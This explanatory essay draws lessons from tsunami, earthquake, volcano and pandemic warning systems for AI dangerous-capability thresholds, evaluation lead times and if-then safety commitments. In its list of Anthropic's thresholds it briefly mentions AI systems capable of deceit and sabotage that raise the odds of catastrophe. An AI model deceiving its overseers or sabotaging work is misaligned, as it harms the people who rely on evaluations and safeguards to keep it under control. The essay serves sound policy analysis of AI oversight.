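# What pandemic and natural-hazard alert systems teach about AI capability warnings

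## What are hazard alert systems and AI capability triggers?

In a hazard alert system, a public body watches for a dangerous event, such as an eruption or the spread of a new disease, and warns people in time to protect themselves. Most systems use alert levels, which are steps on a published scale of how dangerous a situation is or may become. Since 2023 AI developers, and lately some governments, have been building something similar for AI models. They describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, test new models for those abilities, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. These AI arrangements have hardly any record yet, whereas hazard agencies have issued decades of warnings, both good and bad.

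### The warning chain

A warning goes through the same five steps whatever the hazard. Somebody monitors instruments or case reports, and experts judge what the data mean. An agency then sets a level on its published scale and sends out a message, which people have to receive and understand. The last step is action, and it usually falls to somebody else, because a volcanologist who raises the alert level, for example, usually can't order an evacuation. A mayor does that, just as an airline reroutes its own flights and a hospital clears its own beds.

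UNDRR's *Early warning system*, the definition used by the UN's disaster-risk office, lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. A failure in one of them, or poor coordination between them, can make the whole system fail. An older UN review, EIRD's *Living with Risk*, stresses the people in the "early warning chain" (scientists, public authorities and local communities) and calls for redundancy, so that warnings still get through if one link fails. The system can also fail before monitoring starts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how British planners kept an influenza pandemic at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms can pass on, as they did with Covid-19.

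Some agencies leave the alert level entirely to expert judgement. Others set a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off a stated action. For example, the duty officer sounds the sirens if the tide gauge reads above a certain height. Either way, how useful a warning is to the public depends on its lead time, the time between the warning and the arrival of the danger, which must be long enough for people to finish what they need to do.

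### Four hazards and how far ahead they show

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used pandemic phases to describe how far a new influenza virus has progressed, from circulation among animals to sustained spread among people in more than one region of the world. A high phase is a warning mainly to countries the virus has not yet reached, which may have weeks, or a few months at best, before it arrives.

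Volcano alert levels rate the state of a single volcano. In the United States, they rise from Normal to Advisory, Watch and Warning. Rising magma cracks rock, swells the ground and releases gas, and observatories often detect these signs days or weeks before an eruption. But steam-driven explosions can happen with almost no notice.

Nobody can predict the time, place and size of an individual earthquake. Short-term earthquake advice is more modest: after a swarm of small shocks, or one large one, officials tell the public that a bigger earthquake has become more likely for the next few days, though usually still improbable. (The phone alerts that arrive seconds before the shaking are a different thing, since the fault has by then already broken.)

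Tsunami warnings begin after an earthquake. Seismometers locate it within minutes, and coastal gauges and deep-ocean buoys then show whether it caused a tsunami. The wave may reach a coast beside the fault within minutes, but it can take most of a day to reach the far side of the Pacific.

These systems differ a good deal in what the people issuing the warning know. Staff at a tsunami centre know that the sea floor has moved, while an earthquake adviser knows only that the odds of an earthquake have changed.

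### Testing a model for danger

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The AI counterpart to the seismometer is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm.

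*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests whether a model could help with misuse. Evaluators choose tasks that represent the abilities a wrongdoer would need and try to get the model to score highly on them. A low score supports the argument that the model is too weak to help with that kind of misuse and needs no special safeguards. The tasks may be exam questions on dangerous knowledge or long assignments that the model works through by itself. Evaluators also use uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with the other tools they have.

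A recent example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic had specialists use the model on set scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

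It is a fair question. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in words, at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four in its version of July 2026:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
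- models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of that kind;
- AI systems with enough access, and enough capacity for deceit, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe;
- models that automate research, above all research on AI itself.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is close to a formula. A developer could meet it with a model that replaces all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly contributed a good deal to the doubling. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Progress is then 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. A company that makes the 81-fold gain in a single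 year has doubled the pace.

However, a threshold can't work as a trigger without a way to tell when a model has crossed it. Shah and colleagues would tie each threshold to a measurable score, which would serve the same purpose as the tide gauge. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. The monitoring part of the warning chain is therefore running, but the decision still rests on judgement.

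### If-then commitments and the developers' scales

An if-then commitment links the test to the safeguard. Zhang and colleagues credit its general form to Holden Karnofsky: "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". In an example Anthropic gave in February 2026, if a model's skill in biology could help someone make a weapon, the model must have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

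Mengesha and colleagues point out that capability triggers appeal because nobody has to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. The evaluation works as a tripwire, and the developer has decided beforehand who will act and how. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments need to be just as clear about their own role, well before any model crosses a threshold.

By December 2025, on Zhang and colleagues' count, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. The main ones differ in vocabulary:

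- Anthropic attaches a list of planned safeguards to each of its four thresholds. Those for the basic chemical and biological threshold carry the label ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced the first model at that level. The company was by then rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August.
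- Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and undertakes to share information with government authorities when a model reaches one.
- In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risk.

Governments have so far mostly required or encouraged developers to write such scales, and have not issued their own. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their precautions for models past a dangerous-capability threshold. The EU's code of practice calls for risk tiers, including at least one beyond what current models can do. The same company therefore usually runs the tests, interprets them, announces the level and applies the safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially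 between developers, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning system has four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by the event it warned of. A miss is a harmful event that happens without adequate warning. A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by the event, and a correct silence is when there is no warning and no event.

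Suppose an observatory has records of 100 episodes of volcanic unrest, 10 of which ended in an eruption. It counts small earthquakes and has to choose the daily number at which it will raise the alert. With invented figures, two possible triggers might compare like this:

| Trigger | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 earthquakes a day | 6 | 4 | 9 | 81 |
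| 50 earthquakes a day | 9 | 1 | 36 | 54 |

The lower trigger catches three more eruptions but produces 27 more false alarms. Eruptions follow 6 of the 15 alarms (40 per cent) under the higher trigger and 9 of the 45 (20 per cent) under the lower one. Some volcanoes shake hard and then go quiet, and some erupt after very little shaking, so no daily count separates the dangerous episodes from the harmless ones. Moving the trigger reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the observatory needs better evidence, such as gas measurements that distinguish the two groups more sharply. Where to set the trigger depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

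Scores on AI evaluations presumably overlap too. A model may answer exam questions about pathogens well and still be little use in a laboratory. Another may score badly because the testers failed to bring out what it can do, an error that produces misses. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 compliance review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

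A developer can instead accept a higher chance of a false alarm to lower the chance of a miss. One way to do this is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as past a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below it. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not clearly rule this out.

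### The trouble with a trigger at the point of danger

A warning that comes too late to use also counts as a miss. An observatory that issued an alert only when lava appeared at the vent would never raise a false alarm, but it would save few people if the town below needed two days to evacuate. Many capability thresholds, read literally, have the same defect because they describe a model that is already dangerous, and that model has to exist before anyone can test it. Testing also takes time and happens at intervals. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed work. If a developer starts on safeguards only after the test result, the dangerous model will exist before the safeguards do.

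Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares three versions of the company's stock-market prospectus. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration in its development only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind them is finished.

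How late the declaration came is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the unredacted text of the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, nearly four months before the filing. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Outsiders can hardly settle the question, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

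One remedy is to place the trigger short of the danger, and developers have tried or proposed several versions of this. Shah and colleagues propose preparing safeguards based on a forecast of when a model will reach the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of sixfold further scaling between the warning and the danger, but the company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In its current policy, it accepts that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research. Each approach gives developers more time but, like the observatory's lower trigger, is likely to bring more false alarms. Hazard agencies have had to judge, with lives at stake, how far short of the danger to set a trigger and how many false alarms people will tolerate in exchange.

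## How much warning time is enough?

A trigger should be set far enough short of the danger that people have time to respond. The lead time has to exceed the total time needed to detect the danger, decide what to do, tell people and finish the protective action. Tsunami agencies have to fit all of this into minutes or hours. Japan kept close records of its response on March 11, 2011, when the first warning went out on time but with forecast wave heights that were far too low.

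### The time budget of a tsunami warning

For a town on the coast, the condition is:

detection + estimate + decision + broadcast + evacuation < travel time of the wave

Distance and water depth fix the right-hand side, so any time saved has to come from the left-hand side. A tsunami travels at roughly √(g × depth), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Its speed is about 800 kilometres an hour in water 5,000 metres deep and 80 kilometres an hour in water 50 metres deep.

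The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), the only body that issues tsunami warnings to the Japanese public, completes the first three steps in about three minutes. Simulating a tsunami after the earthquake would take too long, so the agency ran its simulations beforehand and had more than 100,000 in its database by 2011 (Ozaki, *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, 2011). The agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes how the system works. About 280 seismometers supply the earthquake's location and a quick magnitude estimate, and the system uses the closest stored case to find a wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast. Staff follow a set procedure, so the decision takes almost no time.

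Some Japanese coasts have only a few minutes between an earthquake and the tsunami. After a 1993 earthquake off Hokkaido, the tsunami arrived before any warning did (Ishiwatari, *Tsunami and Earthquake Warning Systems*, World Bank note).

### Tohoku, March 11, 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46. JMA issued its first warning at 14:49, using a quick magnitude estimate of 7.9, and published expected wave heights a minute later. It raised them twice within the hour:

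| Time | Minutes after the earthquake | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Pacific coast of Aomori |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | 4 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 15:14 | 28 | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:31 | 45 | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m | 8 m |

In between, at about 14:59, the agency announced that a gauge had measured a tsunami of 0.2 metres. The figure was correct but described only the first small movement of the sea. JMA later concluded that such announcements may have led people to think the tsunami was minor and to delay leaving or turn back.

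The staff also lacked the better magnitude that a slower method should have given them by about 15:00, because the shaking had driven most of the country's broadband seismometers off scale. At about 15:10 a GPS buoy about 10 kilometres off the city of Kamaishi rose sharply, and four minutes later JMA responded by doubling its forecast height for Iwate. The wave had passed over sea-floor pressure gauges further out before it reached the buoy, but JMA did not yet have a procedure for updating a warning from their data.

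According to Ozaki, the first large waves reached the Tohoku coast at around 15:30. The first warning therefore gave people about 40 minutes, the first correction about 16, and the second correction none. A family that needed 25 minutes to fetch a grandparent and walk uphill would have been safe by 15:15 if they left on the first warning. They would still have been on the road when the waves arrived if they trusted the sea wall to stop a three-metre wave and left only after the first correction.

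The gauge at Soma, in Fukushima, recorded 9.3 metres before its data stopped, and surveyors from the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) later found traces of water up to 16 metres high around the station at Ofunato, in Iwate. About 20,000 people died or went missing. Nobody knows how many of them would have lived if the first forecast heights had been right, but JMA and Ishiwatari both think the low forecasts probably delayed some evacuations.

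In government interviews that Ishiwatari reports, 60 to 70 per cent of people in the affected areas had not received the revised tsunami heights, and almost half had received no tsunami information or evacuation order. Many were already on the move, and the earthquake had cut power and communications. Volunteer fire crews warned some people with hand-held loudspeakers and fire bells. In Katsurashima they went from door to door, and everybody got out, including 30 disabled people. Elsewhere, the tsunami killed some volunteers who were still ringing their bells.

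An agency that expects to correct itself later is therefore relying on a second message that perhaps a third of its audience will get.

### Why the magnitude stopped at 7.9

JMA calculates its quick magnitude from the largest swing of seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. This works well for ordinary earthquakes, where a bigger rupture produces bigger swings. But a giant earthquake differs from a large one mainly in how much of the fault breaks and for how long. In 2011 the area that raised the tsunami was about 550 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide, and the ground shifted for about three minutes. Nearly all the extra size of such an earthquake shows up in slow waves, with periods of tens or hundreds of seconds, so the fast waves are hardly stronger than those of a magnitude 8 earthquake.

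Seismologists use the term saturation when the reading levels off while the earthquake being measured gets larger. Each whole step on the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so the final figure of 9.0 represents about 45 times as much energy as 7.9.

Moment magnitude, the slower measure, uses the long waves and doesn't level off, but JMA needs around 15 minutes to calculate it. On that day the agency had to fall back on overseas seismometers, which gave it a moment magnitude of 8.8. It had this figure around 50 minutes after the earthquake according to its own later account, or at 17:30 according to Ozaki's. Either way, the figure came too late to matter, because the agency had already raised the warning based on buoy and tide gauge readings.

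A seismometer that has gone off its scale produces a visibly useless record, but the 7.9 looked like any other reading. It also looked plausible, because research had led the agency to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. This match with the forecast gave the staff a reason to trust the number, even though it could hardly have come out much higher.

### Worst case first, and no metres

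JMA introduced a new system on March 7, 2013. The agency kept the three-minute target, because a slower first warning would have left less time to evacuate, but it changed the warning's content.

The Japan Meteorological Agency now checks quickly whether its first magnitude estimate might be too low. One check measures how far strong shaking extends, and another looks directly at the slow waves. A third estimates moment magnitude from accelerometers, and on the 2011 records it reaches 8.8 within 140 seconds. If any check suggests the first estimate may be too low, the agency bases its first warning on the largest earthquake it thinks possible in that area, then replaces this with a measured estimate about 15 minutes later. It does this because the lost corrections showed that a second warning may not reach people, so the first must not be an underestimate.

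In these cases the first bulletin describes the expected wave as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving its height in metres, and may compare it with the 2011 disaster. Earlier figures such as "3 m" implied more precision than the agency had and led people to compare the wave with their sea wall. When JMA later publishes heights in metres, it uses five classes instead of eight and gives the top of each class, so an estimate of 3.5 metres is published as "5 m". While a serious warning is in force, the agency also withholds small early measurements and writes "Currently Observing" instead.

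It also bought better instruments, including three deep-ocean buoys and 80 seismometers that stay on scale in violent shaking. These shorten the time that the public has only the worst case to go on. The drawback of starting with the worst case is that people on some coasts will hear "Huge" and then see a modest wave.

### Palu and Kamchatka

On September 28, 2018, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck near Palu, an Indonesian city at the head of a narrow bay. Underwater and coastal landslides helped raise waves inside the bay, and the first reached parts of the shore within two or three minutes. Indonesia's agency issued its warning about five minutes after the earthquake, which is fast, but the first waves had already hit those beaches. JMA's method would not have saved the people there either, since the size of a landslide tsunami depends little on the magnitude of the earthquake that triggered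 it.

When a tsunami can reach the shore before the fastest possible bulletin, the shaking is the only useful warning. People have to know in advance that a long or strong earthquake means they should get to high ground at once. The Japan Meteorological Agency teaches this in videos for schools, even though it runs one of the fastest warning services in the world.

The first estimates of the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025 were too low, at around 8.0. JMA first issued an advisory for waves of up to one metre, then raised it about an hour later to a warning for up to three metres, before the first waves reached Hokkaido. Hawaii had about six hours before the waves arrived. The early error resembled the one in 2011, but it did little harm on these distant coasts because there was time to correct it. A first estimate needs to be cautious mainly where there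 will be no chance to revise it.

### Earlier warning on weaker evidence

Alerts for earthquake shaking must be sent and acted on within seconds. In 2011 JMA sent an alert 8.6 seconds after the nearest station detected the first, weaker waves, which gave the city of Sendai 15 to 20 seconds before the main shaking. In *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018), Sarah Minson of the US Geological Survey and colleagues asked how much better a system could do if it needed no time to take measurements or send alerts.

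How much warning users get depends on how strong the predicted shaking must be to trigger an alert. A rupture spreads along a fault at roughly three kilometres a second, so a 300-kilometre break takes over a minute and a half. Minson and colleagues assume that nobody can tell at the start how far it will spread. Strong shaking at a distant city requires a very large earthquake, so a user who wants an alert only when strong shaking is expected must wait until the rupture has grown that large. By then the damaging waves may be close. A user who accepts alerts for weak predicted shaking gets them much earlier, but most earthquakes that reach this lower threshold stop growing soon afterwards, so the strong shaking never comes and the alert is a false alarm.

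In a 2019 paper, Minson and colleagues described a second difficulty, which is that shaking varies a good deal from place to place even when the magnitude and location estimates are exactly right. If a system alerts only where it predicts damaging shaking, it will miss many places that suffer damage, and the misses will outnumber the false alarms. They concluded that users who can tolerate false alarms do best with an alert threshold far below the level of shaking that causes damage.

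Which users can tolerate false alarms depends largely on how disruptive the response is. On the day of the Tohoku earthquake, 19 bullet trains were running on the line through the region. A detection system automatically cut their power as soon as it picked up the first seismic waves, and all of them stopped safely. An unnecessary stop causes only a short delay, so after a derailment in 2004 the railway companies had made the system trigger sooner, cutting the time from detection to warning from three seconds to between one and two. Evacuating a city is much more disruptive, and whether people keep responding after several false alarms is a separate question.

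### A nine-month budget for AI

The same sum works for a capability trigger, but in months instead of minutes. Suppose a developer tests its models for a dangerous ability every two months, needs one month to interpret a bad result and decide what to do, and needs six months to finish the safeguards. A model might reach the trigger the day after a test, so the response time can be as long as 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 months.

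These durations are invented for illustration. The calculation also assumes that the ability grows at a steady exponential rate, that a test measures it correctly, and that somebody knows the level at which it becomes dangerous. If the ability doubles every D months, a trigger that leaves T months must then sit at

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−T/D)

For D there are real estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the time horizon of AI models on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that May. With the nine-month budget, the two rates give:

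| Doubling time | Growth over nine months | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 1/2.2 of the dangerous level |
| 4.7 months | 3.8-fold | 1/3.8 of the dangerous level |

Suppose the developer set its trigger at 1/2.2 of the dangerous level in November, and the faster rate turned out to be correct. The danger is then 9/8, or 1.125, doublings past the trigger, which takes only 5.3 months at 4.7 months per doubling. Detection takes up to two months and the decision takes one, leaving as little as 2.3 months for six months of work, so the safeguards arrive up to 3.7 months late. The developer read its tests correctly and met its deadlines, and the safeguards are late only because its estimate of speed went out of date in one winter.

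The developer could lower the trigger to 1/3.8, where it would go off for many models that never become dangerous, or it could shorten the response. Testing every month instead of every two months would save one month and raise the required trigger only to 1/3.3. Building half of the safeguards in advance would cut the last step to three months and the total to six. The trigger could then be 1/2.4, almost where it was under the slower rate. JMA also did work in advance when it ran its simulations before the earthquake.

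### How good are the estimates of speed?

A tsunami forecaster can calculate a wave's speed from the depth of the sea, but AI testers have to infer the speed of AI progress from a handful of models. AISI reports that leaving out any single model can shift its estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, which in the example would put the trigger between 1/4.6 and 1/3.5. It also bases the tasks' human completion times partly on experts' guesses, and warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction. But METR's separate tests on software tasks imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months by AISI's calculation.

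Two models released after the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came out well above both trends. In May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its next large result came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This result points towards faster progress, although a doubling time cannot be calculated from success or failure on a single test.

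This looks more like Palu than Tohoku. If a government had chosen the first occasional success on Zero Energy as an early trigger, it would have had no lead time, because the models went from never succeeding to always succeeding with no stage in between. The institute also found that a later version of Mythos Preview could do noticeably more than the version it tested first, so abilities can jump without the release of a new model. Safeguards for abilities that appear this suddenly have to be in place beforehand.

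The rate can also change because AI speeds up AI research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. METR's November report, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the company's benchmark scores have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. If progress on a dangerous ability sped up by the same factor, a nine-month lead time calculated at the old rate would shrink to between 3.2 and 6 months.

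The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that such measurements describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, triggers tied to benchmarks will go off too early. METR's own November update gives him some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. But the objection is weaker for hacking than for research, because an attacker's program can automatically check whether it has got into a network, and models have improved fastest on tasks with that sort of check.

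Treating half the time horizon as half the danger has a further problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models can cross the lower range quickly, so a trigger set there would give less lead time than the average doubling time suggests.

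### Test suites that run out of scale

Time-horizon measurements also have a ceiling. A tester can estimate the longest task a model can manage only if the suite includes tasks that the model fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite METR was using in May 2026. Small choices in the analysis matter more near the ceiling. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

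AISI reached the same point with its cyber suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped the amount of text each model could process per task. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Both cases are more like the seismometers that went off their scale than the 7.9 estimate. The testers know they have hit the limit and publish the result as a lower bound, but they can't tell how far above it the model is. If a government judged a model dangerous once it could reliably complete 40-hour cyber tasks, the slower doubling time would put the nine-month trigger at about 18 hours, beyond the range of both test suites. The faster one would put it at about 11 hours, just within the range of AISI's suite. A low trigger therefore gives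 a longer lead time and also lets the tests detect when a model passes it.

AI tests can also produce a normal-looking number that is too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error made the horizons look too low, it would exceed the margin of a trigger set at 1/2.2 of the dangerous level, and the model would already be past that level when its measured horizon first reached the trigger.

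Longer tests are the obvious remedy, and METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the skills that AI research requires as "getting harder to measure". Building tests also takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ability being tested would more than double over those five months.

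JMA dealt with a saturated instrument by assuming the worst until a better reading came in. Anthropic's precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4 follows the same reasoning. But JMA expects its better reading within about 15 minutes, while an AI developer may have to wait months for a harder test. In the meantime, the developer has to maintain safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

### The response times governments now assume

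In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the warning's central sentence, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The quoted words are about how long a risk assessment stays valid, but the headline presents them as a forecast of when attacks will come, and CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* gives a similar reading. If assessments do go out of date that quickly, an organisation that reviews its defences once a year is relying on an outdated estimate for much of the year, like the developer in the example above.

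In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would cover the month for deciding in a nine-month budget, but not the six months for action. Officials could use the time to test a model and alert the organisations most at risk, but they could not also build new defences unless the developer agreed to delay the release.

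The time defenders are advised to take to fix security flaws has fallen from months to hours. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to find and fix flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice is not binding, but it fits the speed of the attacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours in a typical run and just over five in its fastest. The centre also advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. Haigh added that the test does not prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the simulated network.

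How much warning these periods give depends on the date they are counted from. Pre-release access is counted back from public release, but the developer has the model earlier. In a letter to the British prime minister on November 30, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some models may never be released. The business site Inc. Russia, which summarises the letter, adds that governments may therefore learn of new abilities after a considerable delay. Anthropic, for instance, finished training an internal model in July and still hadn't released it when METR published its report on November 5. A government relying on 30 days' access before release would have had no right to see that model during those months, although Anthropic's researchers were already using such models to speed up their work.

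## What should an alert level measure?

A timely warning can still lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. On June 11, 2009, WHO raised its influenza alert to the highest of six phases, and governments that had planned for a catastrophe began to carry out those plans. The virus killed far fewer people than the plans assumed. WHO had applied its scale correctly, but the scale measured the virus's geographic spread, and many people thought it measured severity.

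### The six phases of 2009

The fullest account of these events is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had earlier co-written a study of the American swine flu programme of 1976. The phases in force in 2009 were:

| Phase | What had to be observed | Main action in affected countries |
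|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is reported to have infected people | Prepare national plans |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Prepare national plans |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters in people, without sustained spread | Prepare national plans |
| 4 | Spread between people that sustains outbreaks in a community | Rapid containment |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Carry out the national plan |
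| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | Carry out the national plan |

None of the six conditions depends on how ill people become. Phases 5 and 6 differ only in where the virus has spread. Mexico, the United States and Canada belong to the same WHO region, so the virus could spread through all of North America while the alert stayed at phase 5, and the step to phase 6 changed nothing for a hospital in Mexico City.

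The step did matter to countries the virus had not yet reached, and spread is a reasonable thing to measure for them. But people are used to scales on which a higher number means something worse. Doshi's *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* contrasts the phases with the five hurricane categories, which rise with wind speed. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, told the review committee that the phases were meant to raise preparedness gradually without alarming the public, but had done the opposite.

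### From the first cases to phase 6

In mid-April 2009 an American government laboratory identified a new influenza virus in two children in California. By April 23 laboratories in Canada and the United States had matched it to samples from patients in Mexico. WHO convened an emergency committee of outside experts on April 25. On their advice Chan declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. She left the influenza alert at phase 3, then raised it three times:

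- **April 27, phase 4.** The action attached to this phase was rapid containment, an attempt to stop a virus at its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine. The emergency committee advised the same day that the virus had already spread too far for this.
- **April 29, phase 5.** Nine countries had confirmed 148 cases, and an infant in Texas had become the first person to die outside Mexico.
- **June 11, phase 6.** By that day 74 countries had reported 28,774 confirmed cases and 144 deaths.

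Phase 4 lasted two days, and nobody could carry out its main action in that time. The review committee concluded that the scale had more stages than distinct responses.

According to the WHO review, the organisation waited to declare phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, although some critics later accused it of rushing. Two days before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told reporters that phase 6 would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that more people were becoming seriously ill. On June 11, Chan described the pandemic as moderate and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

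The official count eventually reached 18,449 deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013). That count includes only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and most patients were never tested. In 2012 an international team led by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. That is close to WHO's estimate at the time for seasonal influenza, 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year.

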